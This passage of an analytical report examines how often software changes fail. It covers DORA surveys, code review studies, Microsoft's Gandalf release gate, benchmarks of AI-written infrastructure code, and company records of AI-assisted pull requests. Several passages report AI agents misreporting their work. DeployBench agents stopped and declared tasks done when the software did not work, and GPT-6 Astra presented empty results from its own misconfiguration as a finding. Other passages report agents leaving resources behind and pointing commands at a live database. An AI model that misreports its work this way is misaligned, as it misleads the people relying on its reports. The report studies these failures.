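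A survey of people also gives too little weight to teams that release often. If one team makes 200 releases a month and 2% fail, while another makes one release a month and 40% fail, the average of the two rates is 21%, but only about 2% of all their releases fail. Release frequency varied almost as much in the survey, where about 16% of respondents said they released several times a day and 24% said once a month or less. A team with 12 releases a year also cannot tell a true failure rate of 2% from one of 8%, because a single failure is 8.3% of its releases.

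Older DORA reports sorted teams into tiers such as "elite" and "low", and companies often adopted the elite failure rate as a target. RedMonk (2025) explains that this was a mistake because DORA created new tiers each year by grouping similar respondents, so each tier's failure rate kept changing.

The 2025 survey does not describe changes that people made without AI either, because 90% of respondents used AI at work. But 61% had never used an agent that makes changes without direct oversight, so people probably still directed most of the changes, even when AI had written some of the code.

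In the same DORA survey, 56.5% of respondents said they could generally restore service within a day of a failed change, while the rest needed longer. Forty-seven percent said that more than 16% of their releases were unplanned and made only to fix a bug that users had encountered, while 38% reported a change failure rate above 16%. A bug that does not need an urgent repair can still lead to an unplanned release later.

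### Review, approval and testing in the field

In 2014, McIntosh and colleagues compared code reviews with later defects in three open-source projects, Qt, VTK and ITK. They measured coverage (the share of changes to each component that were reviewed) and participation (how much reviewers engaged). A *silent approval*, one without written comments, counts fully towards coverage but is a sign of low participation.

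The researchers estimated that components with low review coverage had up to two additional defects after release, and those with low review participation had up to five. Their models adjusted for other features of the components, such as size and complexity, but this is still a correlation. A neglected component might get both careless reviews and careless programming. These figures are the largest effects in the models, and they count defects, which do not necessarily cause failures. The randomised trial at Lucent is better evidence that a second reader finds more faults, although it did not track the code once it was in use.

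Less evidence supports approval by people outside the team. In its 2019 survey, DORA found no evidence that a more formal approval process was associated with a lower change failure rate. Respondents who needed a senior manager or a change advisory board to approve important changes were 2.6 times as likely to be in the lowest performance tier.

The second result is weaker than it sounds, because the tiers were also based on how fast teams delivered changes, and waiting for a board takes time. Companies may also set up boards because their changes have been failing, which could hide a real benefit. Another possible reason for the lack of benefit is that developers find ways to get changes live without review. According to Google, when operations staff introduce launch reviews, developers learn to make fewer "launches" and more "incremental updates", and they split up products so that fewer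 features need a review.

Failure records can show what automated tests miss, but they are a poor way to evaluate the tests, because a fault that a test catches never becomes a failure. Oppenheimer and colleagues found that companies' test machines tended to be set up slightly differently from the live ones, despite good intentions. Microsoft had the same problem years later. Its engineers often tested updates with the latest hardware and software, then installed them on machines that had older versions.

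### How Microsoft halts a release

Because tests miss such faults, large companies often use a *staged release*, in which a change goes to a small part of the live system first and stops if measurements get worse. Li, Cheng and colleagues (2020), in *Gandalf*, describe the software that makes this decision for Microsoft's cloud service, Azure. An update must pass through environments called Stage, Canary and Pilot before it reaches the main production regions, the less busy ones first. Microsoft's *Advancing safe deployment with AIOps* presents Gandalf as the last of four protections, after testing, the staged release itself and simpler monitors that each watch one component.

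The hard part is deciding which update to blame. Azure had more than 300 releases a day when the researchers wrote, and about 45% of its clusters of machines received more than one on the same day. Machines also fail for unrelated reasons all the time. Gandalf works through the following steps:

1. It collects error messages, performance measurements and a record of every update, then groups similar messages into types of fault.
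2. It predicts how often each type of fault should occur in the next hour, based on the past 30 days. A count more than four standard deviations from the prediction is an anomaly.
3. Each fault on a machine counts as a vote against every component updated there beforehand. A fault that occurred before an update counts as a veto, because the update cannot have caused it.
4. It combines the votes and vetoes into a score for each update, giving most weight to faults within an hour of the update.
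5. It checks where the faults occurred. If fewer than 80% of the machines with the fault had received the update, it stops blaming that update.
6. It reduces the blame on older updates, so that a familiar error caused by a new update does not count against an old one.
7. A statistical classifier looks at how many machines, clusters and customers the fault has affected, and decides whether the release should go on. Engineers' verdicts on past releases supplied the training data.
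8. If the decision is "no-go", the release system stops the update automatically, and the team that owns it receives the evidence.

The score in step 4 is a sum over four periods after the update, the shortest of which is one hour:

score = Σ *w* × log((*P* − *B* + 1) / (*B* + 1))

Here *P* is the number of votes in a period, *B* is the number of vetoes from the 72 hours before the update, and *w* is the weight of the period (8, 4, 2 or 1). If 4 faults come before an update and 40 follow within an hour, the logarithm for that hour is about 2.0. If 19 faults come before it instead, the logarithm is about 0.1, because the machines were already failing.

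Gandalf runs this analysis at two speeds. The fast version uses data from only the hour before and after each update and produces a decision in about five minutes. The slower version takes about three hours but uses 30 days of data, so it can detect faults that appear late. In one case, an update to a network program began crashing machines a day after installation because an old version of the firmware conflicted with a new driver.

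### How well it worked

The clearest results are for the services with which customers create and manage their virtual machines. Gandalf made decisions on more than 1,200 deployments, each to one region. Assuming that each alert concerned one deployment, the counts that Li and colleagues report come to roughly this:

| | Deployment was faulty | Deployment was sound |
|---|---|---|
| Gandalf stopped it | 37 | 2 |
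| Gandalf approved it | 2 | About 1,160 |

Of Gandalf's 39 alerts, 37 were correct, a precision of 94.9%. It also caught 37 of the 39 known faulty deployments, a catch rate of 94.9%. The paper reports this catch rate as 99.8%, which is inconsistent with its own counts. The researchers may have calculated the wrong ratio, since 99.8% matches the share of approved deployments that turned out to be sound.

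The same counts give a failure rate based on records with a known number of attempts, which is rare. About 3% of these deployments were faulty, even though Azure's engineers review and test changes before release. The share of separate updates with faults may be different, because one faulty update can go to several regions. The 3% also leaves out faults that nobody traced to a deployment. It applies to only one company, but it is still better evidence than the 12% in DORA's survey.

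Gandalf caught 155 critical failures during 2018 in software on the machines that host customers' work. Its precision was 92.4%, which implies about 13 false alarms. Li and colleagues also report "100% recall", by which they mean that no faulty release caused a high-impact outage, so smaller failures may have got through. Of the releases that Gandalf flagged as suspicious, 99.2% were stopped before they reached the main production regions.

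These figures measure how well Gandalf detects bad releases, not how many outages it prevented, because nobody ran Azure without it for comparison. The simpler monitors might eventually have caught some of the same faults. The researchers also removed parts of the design and reran the analysis on real releases. Without step 6, precision fell by 58.8%. Gandalf also depends heavily on human knowledge. Engineers had adjusted the importance of 47% of the fault types, and removing the adjustments for new types lowered the catch rate by 73.2%.

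People can also overrule the system. When Gandalf stopped an update to one service, the team responsible decided from past experience that the errors were unrelated, and the release manager let the update continue. Gandalf stopped it again in the Pilot regions. The team then investigated and confirmed that the update was at fault. A fix was in place before customers in those regions reported problems.

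Staged release limits how many machines a fault reaches, but the first machines still get the fault. One faulty update in Azure deleted an important folder but caused no errors until a later update tried to use the folder, and Gandalf then flagged the later update as the cause. Staged release works only when a change can start small, so it cannot be used for a command that empties a site's only database. The website that lost 22 tables in July 2026 would have needed a backup or a test copy of its data instead.

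### Applying these records to unreviewed changes

Azure's 3% rate is for changes that people had already reviewed and tested, so the rate for the same changes without review could hardly be lower. In the experiments on finding errors, one careful reader found about half the faults in a piece of code. If reviewers at Azure also catch half, and no other check would catch those faults, skipping review would roughly double the rate to 6%. The increase would probably be smaller, because tests would catch some of those faults.

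Unreviewed changes are seldom like reviewed ones. People may skip review because a change is tiny and easy to undo, which would make it safer than average. They may also skip it because a service is down and they are in a hurry, and errors are then several times as common, judging by Swain and Guttman's multipliers. The 3% is therefore a minimum for unreviewed changes only if their size, purpose and author are similar to those of reviewed changes. A database command that an AI agent writes for a small website differs from an Azure engineer's change in all three, and there is usually no staged release to stop a mistake.

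## Tests of machine-written operational code

Azure's failure rate is for code that people wrote. The most detailed figures for AI-written code come from benchmarks, in which researchers give every model the same tasks and usually have a program mark the answers.

### How a benchmark produces an error rate

A benchmark's error rate is the share of tasks that a model fails. A model that solves 116 of 186 tasks has an error rate of 38%. This can't be compared with a rate of 2 faults per 100 lines, because one task may need a ten-line file and another a day's work, and an answer with three faults counts as a single failure.

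Measured success rates also depend on how many attempts the model gets. Some researchers count a task as solved if any of five attempts succeeds, which makes sense for a programmer who can test each attempt and throw away the bad ones. If a command runs on a live database as soon as the model writes it, only the first attempt counts.

A failed task is often harmless, because the system rejects the faulty file and nothing changes. A solution can also pass and still do harm, because the checker tests only for problems its designers thought of. For example, if the task is to make a website reachable from the internet and the checker only requests a page, a firewall rule that exposes the whole server would pass.

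### Cloud configuration

Jouini (2026), in *Verifier-First Evaluation of Agentic LLMs for Infrastructure-as-Code Generation*, separates harmless failures from more dangerous ones. The study gave three models 186 requests for Terraform files, which describe the cloud equipment that Terraform should build. Each file went through three checks:

1. Terraform's "validate" command checks that the file is well formed and uses only settings that exist.
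2. Its "plan" command works out what Terraform would build or change, without doing it.
3. A separate program compares the plan with written rules about what the task required.

Terraform would not act on a file that failed either of the first two checks. A file that fails only the third is riskier, because Terraform is ready to build something other than what the user needed. Jouini's counts for the two larger models work out as follows:

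| Model and help | Rejected by Terraform | Accepted but wrong | Correct | Share of accepted files that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, one attempt | 91 | 18 | 77 | 19% |
| GPT-5.4, one attempt | 42 | 28 | 116 | 19% |
| GPT-4o, looking up documentation | 46 | 9 | 131 | 6% |
| The same, with up to three retries | 15 | 14 | 157 | 8% |
| The same, with the rules visible | 10 | 3 | 173 | 2% |

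GPT-5.4, which is several versions behind OpenAI's latest model, solved 62% of the tasks, compared with 41% for the older GPT-4o. It did better because Terraform rejected fewer of its files. The files Terraform accepted were just as likely to be wrong as GPT-4o's, so GPT-5.4 produced more files that were accepted but wrong (28, compared with 18), although a difference of that size could be due to chance. A user who judged the two models by how often Terraform rejected their files would see a large improvement and might stop checking the accepted ones.

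Looking up the documentation helped GPT-4o the most, and retries improved its results further. Retries mostly worked quickly or not at all, with 83% of tasks passing within two attempts and 16% using all four.

After the retries, 14 accepted but wrong files remained, mostly because the requests had left out some of what the rules required. The number fell to 3 when Jouini showed the model the rules themselves. Companies also have rules that nobody thinks to put in a request, such as which country customer data must stay in.

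It is hard to say whether GPT-5.4's first drafts are better or worse than a programmer's. A 38% failure rate would correspond to about 0.9 faults per 100 lines if its files averaged 50 lines, or about 2.3 if they averaged 20. Industrial inspectors found between 1.9 and 3.7 faults per 100 lines of human code, which is roughly the same range, but neither the checker nor the inspectors found every fault.

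A second benchmark, *Security-First Evaluation of Text-to-Terraform* (2026), had seven models write 510 Terraform files each. Terraform's first check accepted 85% of GPT-5.4's files, almost the same share as in Jouini's test. Of those accepted files, 73% then produced a plan, compared with 89% for Claude Opus 4. Across all seven models, 346 of the 413 failures at the planning stage occurred because the file left a value for the user to fill in and the test supplied none. Someone running the file by hand could have typed in the value in a few seconds.

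Scores have risen quickly. GPT-4 solved only 19% of the tasks in the 2024 version of Jouini's benchmark, which had some faulty checks that Jouini later corrected. *SWE-InfraBench* (Tarasova, Balp-Straffon and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models, most of them from 2024 and 2025, on 100 edits to existing cloud projects. The best, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, solved 34% at the first attempt and reached 64% with a second attempt after seeing detailed error messages. The researchers warn that those messages sometimes contained the value the test expected, so the gain may be smaller in real projects.

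### Commands, installation and business tools

Terminal-Bench tests agents on long tasks that they carry out by typing commands into a computer. On version 4.0, MindStudio reports scores of 57.9% for GPT-6 Astra, 55.8% for Claude Fable 5.1 and 37.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Claw Times, citing Stanford University's AI Index, reports that agents had earlier improved from 20% to 77.3% on Terminal-Bench, presumably on an easier version. The lower scores on version 4.0 do not mean that agents have become worse. The overall score does not separately measure how agents perform on the commands that matter most here, such as those that delete database records.

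*DeployBench* (2026) tested whether agents could get published research software running on an empty cloud machine. Five leading models, all using the same agent software, attempted 51 tasks, each with its own checking program. The worst model completed 7.8% and the best 51.0%.

In 102 of the 181 failed runs, the agent decided to stop. The paper treats this as a problem of judging when the work is complete. If all 74 successful runs also ended with the agent stopping, the software was not working in 58% of the runs that the agent chose to end. The agent may have reported failure in some of those runs, but its statement that it has finished is still weak evidence that the work is complete.

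Agents do much better on shorter, more familiar jobs. *Fable 5 vs. GLM-5.2 on real-world agentic tasks* (Gjorgjievski, 2026) tested two models on 47 tasks in live accounts with 17 business services, including Salesforce, GitHub and the alerting service PagerDuty. Claude Fable 5 completed all 47, and GLM-5.2 completed 45. The test came from Composio, which sells software for connecting agents to such services. A perfect score on 47 tasks also does not rule out a failure rate of several percent, because a model that fails 6% of tasks on average would still complete all 47 about one time in 18.

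Kryukov and Petrov (2026) tested models on 21 programming tasks in Ruby on Rails, a toolkit for building websites. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5 each passed 58 of 63 runs, or 92%.

Results for the best model on each test range from 51% to 100%, mostly because the testers chose different tasks. VentureBeat cites an AI Index finding that agents fail about one in three attempts on structured benchmarks, but an average over such different tests is a poor estimate of how often any particular script will fail.

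### Repairs to running services

*InfraBench* (2026) covers the installation, operation, maintenance and removal of cloud services. It treats each task as a controlled operation on real infrastructure and evaluates more than whether the service works again. Failures persisted after agents had restored the service's basic function. In all 18 configurations tested, agents also left parts of their work behind when cleaning up.

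A check that only tests whether a service is responding would miss dormant faults. For example, an agent might open a temporary database connection while looking for a fault, fix the fault and leave the connection open. Customers would notice an immediate improvement, but an attacker could use the open connection later. The operators at Rutgers left similar faults, such as a new version of a web server that depended on the old version's folder.

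### Spreadsheet formulas

Thorne (2024), in *Understanding and Evaluating Trust in Generative AI and Large Language Models*, explains what causes errors in AI-written formulas but does not measure how often they occur. Drawing on earlier studies, Thorne lists features of a request that seem to lead models to invent an answer, including uncertainty, negation, some mathematical operations and anything the model has to infer. The models studied are now old, so current ones probably handle all of these better.

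Thorne also points out that incomplete requests make wrong formulas more likely, a problem that depends less on the model. Users who don't know the subject well are both more likely to leave something out and less able to spot the resulting error. Formulas also lack the protection that Terraform provides, since a spreadsheet program will add up the wrong column without warning.

### Faults in code that passes its tests

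Tarasova and colleagues caution that a solution can pass all their tests and still be wasteful, wrongly configured or insecure once it is running. Jouini's figures measure part of this problem. About a fifth of the files that Terraform accepted at the first attempt broke a rule about what the task required. Those rules describe the intended result, so they would not catch every security hole.

The *Security-First Evaluation* looked for such holes with Checkov and Trivy, two programs that scan configuration files for known weaknesses. It scanned only the files that had passed Terraform's first check. This is sensible because nobody can attack equipment that Terraform refuses to build, but it means the results measure risk per valid file. A model that writes more valid files can expose more equipment in total, even if each file is as safe as before. Like the spreadsheet-checking programs in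 earlier experiments, the scanners recognise patterns but cannot take the owner's intentions into account. A storage folder that anyone can read, for example, may be the right choice for a website's pictures, but it would be a serious security failure if it held customer records.

A project's maintainers can also reject working code, for instance because it duplicates existing code or will be hard to change later. The FrontierCode benchmark tries to account for this by requiring solutions to meet the standards of a production codebase as well as work correctly. On its hardest tasks, Claude Fable 5 scored 29.3%, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 13.4% and GPT-5.5 scored 5.7%, according to Vellum's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5 Benchmarks Explained*.

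Tech Jacks Solutions (2026) lists the same Fable 5 model's scores on two benchmarks that use real programming problems and judge the answers by automatic tests. The model scored 95.5% on SWE-bench Verified and 80.3% on the harder SWE-bench Pro. FrontierCode's tasks are different and more difficult, so part of the gap between these scores and the model's FrontierCode score comes from code that doesn't work. The gap therefore doesn't mean that maintainers would reject two-thirds of the changes that pass. Measuring the actual share they would reject would require maintainers to judge the same changes that had passed the tests.

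### What agents finish at OpenAI and Epoch AI

Benchmark designers choose tasks that a program can mark, and most work can't be marked that way. Two organisations have published records of how AI systems performed on the organisations' own work.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's coding agents finished tasks from its researchers without human help. The estimate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that from August to mid-October, agents succeeded 79% of the time at watching training runs for problems, but only 25% of the time at writing code for running finished models and serving them to users.

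The 25% success rate on serving tasks is the figure most relevant here, because serving code connects a model to its users. A task also counts against the agent if a person had to supply a missing fact or change the plan, so the figure does not mean that three-quarters of the agents' serving code was faulty. Serving tasks may also have been longer than monitoring tasks, which would lower their success rate regardless of the kind of code involved.

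OpenAI warns that researchers may have changed which tasks they gave to agents, so better delegation could explain part of the improvement since March. In an earlier report, which Fortune (2026) covered in September, more than half of the successful tasks on which agents worked for four to eight hours had needed at least one intervention. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), researchers also complained about the agents' judgement and "AI slop".

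Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies AI progress, graded models by the standards it applies to its own staff. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that in October it gave six models 11 realistic tasks. These ranged from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra came top, each meeting 65% of the requirements on average. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) stress in *We tried to automate Epoch* that this does not mean the models completed 65% of the tasks. Epoch would have rejected every output or sent it back for changes.

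One failure, of a kind familiar to people who run live systems, began with a minor configuration error. GPT-6 Astra was running a small experiment on other models and set the limit on answer length too low, so 22% of the runs returned nothing. It then reported the empty results as an important finding about the models' abilities, which would have misled anyone who read only the summary.

Epoch repeated the exercise in November with newer models, and Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of the six met the standard, not even the two that lead Epoch's index of benchmark results. Epoch's selection of tasks makes the models look somewhat worse than they are, because it had dropped a simple chart-making task once Fable 5.1 could usually do it on the first try. Few of the tasks involved changing a running system, so the scores are better evidence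 of how well models handle loosely defined work than of how often they damage live systems.

### How machine mistakes differ from human ones

Few of the machine errors in these tests look like human slips. Tarasova and colleagues classed 40% to 85% of each model's errors as syntax errors, but most of those came from using a component's settings wrongly, with mistakes about which settings exist rather than typos.

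An extreme form is the invented name, where a model uses a plausible setting that has never existed. Invented names made up half of a small model's failures in one of Jouini's tests, but only 9% of GPT-4o's. Retries often failed to fix them because Terraform's error message identifies the setting that is not allowed but doesn't give the right one. On a live system, invented names are among the safest mistakes because the system usually rejects them. A name that exists but belongs to something else is far more dangerous, as when an agent gave the live database's address instead of the scratch database's.

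People and models both commonly leave things out. Models omit clean-up steps and unstated requirements, much as students in the spreadsheet experiments omitted the size of the building crew. The benchmarks classify errors differently from those experiments, so they don't show whether omissions make up a larger share of machine errors than of human errors.

People are overconfident too, and few of Panko's students suspected errors in their own spreadsheets. But a colleague who is unsure often sounds unsure, while a model, as Thorne notes, tends to use the same authoritative tone whether it is right or wrong. This makes it harder for the reader to tell where to look for errors.

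### The same mistake, many times over

Models often fail at the same request again and again. Tarasova and colleagues gave several models five separate attempts at each of their 100 tasks. If each attempt had the same chance of success whatever the task, a model that succeeds 29% of the time would solve 82% of the tasks at least once. The real figures were much lower:

| Model | Success per attempt | Solved at least once in five, if chance were equal | Actually solved at least once |
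|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 29% | 82% | 41% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 26% | 78% | 47% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 25% | 76% | 46% |
| OpenAI o3 | 23% | 73% | 45% |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed 59 of the 100 tasks all five times. These are old models, but Kryukov and Petrov's results for Claude Fable 5.1 show the same pattern on a small scale. It passed 20 of the 21 Rails tasks at least once. Each task was run three times, so the task it never passed accounts for three of its five failures. If every run had had the same 8% chance of failing, the chance of at least one of the 21 tasks failing all three runs would have been only about 1%.

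Human errors cluster too, but no single programmer writes the same script afresh for thousands of customers.

Using a model from another company may help less than one would hope. In the *Security-First Evaluation*, the missing value caused all but 67 of the 413 planning failures. GPT-5.4 had 117 planning failures and Gemini 2.5 Pro had 98, so the two companies' models must have made this same harmless omission at least 50 and 31 times, respectively.

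A mistake can also spread when later work builds on it. The Rundown AI reports that OpenAI withdrew three mathematical manuscripts in October after finding a sign error that undermined one argument and the work that depended on it.

Repetition leaves the average error rate unchanged and makes very large losses more likely. Imagine a hosting company with 1,000 customers, each of whom asks for a script to clear out old files. On average, 1% of the scripts delete something important. The company's staff can restore 50 sites in a day. The outcome depends on how the mistakes are related:

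| How the mistakes arise | Average number of damaged sites | Chance of no damage | Chance of more than 50 damaged sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each script has its own 1% chance of being faulty | 10 | 0.004% | Practically zero |
| There is a 10% chance that the model has a bad habit, which then spoils 10% of the scripts | 10 | 90% | 10% |
| Every customer gets the same script, which has a 1% chance of being faulty | 10 | 99% | 1%, and then all 1,000 are damaged |

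With unrelated mistakes, the company has about ten sites to restore and can plan for that. In the last case it will almost certainly have none, and once in a hundred times it will have 20 days' work to do at once. Statisticians express the difference with a correlation, ρ, which is 0 when the mistakes are unrelated and 1 when all the scripts are right or wrong together. For *n* scripts with a fault rate *p*, the variance, which measures how widely the number of damaged sites spreads around its average, is:

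variance = *n* × *p* × (1 − *p*) × (1 + (*n* − 1) × ρ)

With 1,000 scripts, even a correlation of 0.09, as in the middle row, makes the variance about 90 times as large.

Shared mistakes are also harder to discover from experience. If the company has run 50 different jobs of the kind in the last row, each on all 1,000 sites, there is a 61% chance that it has never seen a failure. Its staff could easily conclude that the model does not make this sort of mistake.

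A staged release works better against shared mistakes than unrelated ones, as long as the damage shows up quickly. If the company tried each clean-up on ten sites first, it would catch a fault in the shared script every time, and only ten sites would be damaged instead of 1,000. With unrelated mistakes, the ten sites would include one with a faulty script only about 10% of the time, and the company would learn almost nothing about the other 990 from a clean result.

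## Company records of AI-written changes

By 2026, AI systems were writing most of the changes to working software at some companies. The two most detailed sets of company records of these changes seem to contradict each other. At one company, output doubled and the share of their work that programmers undid did not rise. Across thousands of teams at other companies, failures per change more than tripled.

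### A company that set out to double its output

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company asked its engineers to use AI to double their output within twelve months. The company measured output in merged *pull requests* per engineer per month. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, submitted for others to check and merge into the shared code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 of the company's developers and their 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The company supplied the data but took no part in the analysis.

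Developers who took up AI early had already been far more productive than others, so the researchers compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI. They also adjusted for any change in output over the same months among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same. Suppose a developer goes from 20 pull requests a month to 30, while such colleagues go from 20 to 22. The developer's output rose by 50% and the colleagues' by 10%, so the estimated effect of AI is 1.5 ÷ 1.1, or an increase of about 36%.

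The researchers' main equation does this for all the developers at once:

log(*y*) = *a* + *m* + *b* × *A* + *e*

Here *y* is the number of pull requests a developer opened in a month, *a* is that developer's usual level, and *m* is whatever affected everybody that month. *A* is 1 if the developer used AI that month and 0 if not, and *e* is the unexplained remainder. The estimate of *b* was 0.201, which corresponds to 22% more pull requests.

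The gain behind that average grew with use. Starting to use AI raised a developer's output by about 12%, and the total gain reached about 46% by April 2026. Two stricter methods gave average effects of only 14% and 18%, and the 18% effect could have been due to chance.

The company still reached its target. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. Much of that rise came in early 2026 and affected everyone at once, so the researchers cannot tell how much of it was due to AI. The median pull request also grew from 35 changed lines to 61, so developers did not reach the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces.

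### Fewer changes with a human reader

The total number of pull requests grew 3.1 times, partly because the company had more developers. The number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5 times, so each reviewer's load roughly doubled. The company coped mainly by handing reviews to AI:

| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A comment written by a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
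| Silent approval only | About 50% | About 50% |
| An AI review | About 19% | About 84% |

The share of pull requests that no other person had reviewed rose from 11% to 32%. There were also 3.1 times as many pull requests, so the number of unreviewed changes grew about ninefold. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while approvals without comment roughly doubled per reviewer.

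These shares describe the whole company over time and have no comparison group. After June 2025, AI reviewers checked most pull requests whether or not the author used AI, so colleagues who worked without AI lost human reviewers too. The study's comparison with these colleagues can therefore isolate the effect of using AI to write code, but not the effect of losing human review.

### Reverts and repairs

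A *revert* is a change that undoes an earlier one. Reverts fell slightly as a share of all pull requests, and their share did not rise among developers who started using AI. Reverts should have become more common if weaker review had let through many more bad changes.

He and colleagues found that pull requests the company labelled as AI-written were 6.7 percentage points less likely than others to be reverts. They did not trace each revert to the change it undid, so the result does not show that programmers undo AI-written changes less often than other changes.

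The researchers also checked whether developers had to repair their AI-written changes soon after merging them. Within seven days of an AI-written change, the developer was 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same collection of code than after other changes. But the developer was also 4.8 points more likely to open a new feature there, which a faulty change should not cause, so developers who made AI-written changes were apparently just busier. The remaining difference of 0.3 points was well within the range of chance.

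This test could miss a serious problem. The published significance level implies a margin of error of about two percentage points either way, while the failure rate for the Azure deployments described earlier was only about 3%. The test also counts only repairs by the original author.

The researchers estimate that, at the level of AI use in April 2026, developers opened 1.8 times as many pull requests as they would have without AI and 2.6 times as many bug fixes, which raised bug fixes' share of pull requests by over 40%. Some of that increase may reflect AI-written titles, which made fixes easier for the researchers to recognise. The data also do not show whether the extra fixes repaired old faults or new ones.

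He and colleagues interpret their results as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. They warn that counting reverts and quick fixes misses incidents, undiscovered defects and code that gradually becomes harder to maintain.

### Faros and the tripling of incidents

Faros' *The Acceleration Whiplash* (2026) is much more alarming. It uses two years of records covering 22,000 developers in more than 4,000 teams. Faros compared each team's two quarters of lowest AI use with its two quarters of highest use. Incidents per pull request were 242.7% higher in the high-use quarters, and bugs per developer were 54% higher. An incident here is a failure in a live system, such as an outage or a security breach.

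Faros has a commercial interest in the subject. It sells software that measures engineering teams, and now also offers to track companies' AI spending and control which models they use. Its report recommends better measurement and better guidance for coding agents, both of which it sells. The figures may still be right, but nobody outside the company can check them against the original records.

The method makes it hard to separate the effect of AI from other changes over time, because a team's quarters of highest AI use are usually its most recent ones and there is no comparison group of teams without AI. A growing company may record more incidents because it has more customers or because it has become better at tracking incidents. Faros also published only measures that had a statistically significant relationship with AI use and data from at least six companies, so any measure of quality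 that stayed flat would be missing from the report.

The headline figure, a 242.7% rise in incidents per pull request, is also hard to reconcile with the rest of the report. Monthly incidents rose by 57.9%, and merged pull requests per developer rose by 16.2%. If the teams stayed the same size, incidents per pull request should have risen by only about 36%. A 242.7% rise would mean that the total number of pull requests fell by more than half.

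Averaging percentages could produce such a gap, though Faros does not explain how it combined the teams' results. Suppose one team goes from 1 incident a month to 8, while another goes from 20 to 18, and both merge as many changes as before. The two percentage changes average to a 345% increase, but total incidents rise by only 24%. Faros' *Frequently Asked Questions* calls the figure a probability in a heading, but the text below says it is a ratio and not a probability, since several incidents can be linked to one pull request and some have nothing to do with the latest change.

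The bug figures are more consistent with each other. A 54% rise in bugs per developer and a 16.2% rise in pull requests per developer imply about 33% more bugs per pull request, close to the 28.7% that Faros reports. But the average pull request also grew by 51.3%. Combined with Faros's 28.7% figure, that suggests bugs per changed line may have fallen by about 15%. Faros says it has yet to test whether larger changes explain most of the decline in quality.

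Faros also found that 31.3% more pull requests merged without any review. This is an increase from a starting point that Faros does not publish, but several retellings misstate it as the share of all pull requests that merge without review. If 10 in every 100 had merged without review before, the new figure would be about 13.

"Without any review" also means that neither a person nor an AI system looked at the change. The increase could be larger if it included changes that only an AI system had read. Fewer than 1% of the pull requests came from agents working on their own initiative, so the records almost entirely describe people working with AI tools.

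### A later report with different numbers

Faros published a follow-up called *The Speed Trap* later in 2026, based on the most recent 12 months of records. Faros' *The AI code quality mirage* (2026) summarises its results, and Faros' *Key Takeaways from the DORA Report 2025* lists some of the company's 2025 figures alongside those from *The Acceleration Whiplash*:

| Increase with greater AI use | 2025 report | *The Acceleration Whiplash* | *The Speed Trap* |
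|---|---|---|---|
| Merged pull requests per developer | 98% | 16.2% | Not in the summary |
| Size of a pull request | 154% | 51.3% | 71.8% |
| Bugs per developer | 9% | 54% | Not in the summary |
| Bugs per pull request | Not listed | 28.7% | 43.9% |
| Incidents per pull request | Not measured | 242.7% | 14.5% |
| Monthly incidents | Not listed | 57.9% | 125.4% |
| Merges without any review | Not listed | 31.3% | 76.3% |

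The increase in incidents per pull request fell from 242.7% to 14.5% within about six months. Faros suggests that individual changes may have become safer since companies first adopted AI. But incidents per pull request still rose, and if the later report's baseline was a period when teams were already using AI heavily, the 14.5% comes on top of some of the earlier increase.

*The Speed Trap* reports that monthly incidents rose by 125.4% and incidents per pull request by 14.5%. These figures are consistent if the number of pull requests roughly doubled, as it did for each developer at the company that He and colleagues studied. In that case, most of the extra incidents came from the increase in pull requests.

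In the 2025 figures, by contrast, bugs per developer rose by 9% while merged pull requests rose by 98%, which implies a fall of about 45% in bugs per pull request. Faros cautions that its first two reports used separate samples rather than following one group of companies over time. The results vary so much that even their direction may depend on which companies are in the sample.

### Records from other companies

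The best comparison with Faros is a working paper by the Harvard economists Fiona Chen and James Stratton, who used records from Jellyfish, another seller of engineering measurement tools. *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* (Woodruff, 2026) describes the November 2026 version, which covers 720,542 engineers at 655 firms from January 2021 to August 2026. Chen and Stratton use differences in when firms adopted AI to separate AI's effect from general trends.

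After firms adopted coding agents, pull requests rose by 35.7%, but bug reports per developer did not change significantly. If the pull request figure is also per developer, bug reports per pull request fell by roughly a quarter. Jellyfish, summarising an earlier draft of the study that covered 100,000 engineers at 500 companies, had also reported that code quality did not seem to be suffering.

After reading the paper, Woodruff withdrew a claim he had made days earlier, that teams using AI release more code and cause more failures. He notes that companies paying for such measurement tools may be more disciplined than most, and that the paper contains no data on incidents. In one of its 21 interviews, an engineer described outages caused by AI-generated changes, after which the company began requiring a senior engineer to approve AI-generated code.

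Some companies report better results. According to *Speeding up code review with `small-change`* (2026), the average engineer at the credit card company Imprint merges four times as many pull requests as two years earlier. From one half-year to the next, incidents fell by 42% and critical incidents by 78%. The post doesn't give the underlying counts, so the 78% could be a fall from nine critical incidents to two. Companies with bad results also have less reason to publish them.

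Spotify's monthly merged code changes more than doubled with AI. InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (2026) reports that the company then reviewed its reliability controls, including testing and its ability to undo releases. The review suggests Spotify expected more changes to bring more risk, but it doesn't show how many changes failed.

A study that ended in early 2026 may have covered an unusually bad period for companies. *Your AI software factory has an inventory problem* (Confident Commit, 2026) analyses more than 22 million automated build and test runs from August 2026. The share of successful runs on main branches, the shared copies of programs into which teams merge their changes, had recovered from a five-year low. These runs usually happen before release, so they do not measure damage to live systems.

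### What developers and managers believe

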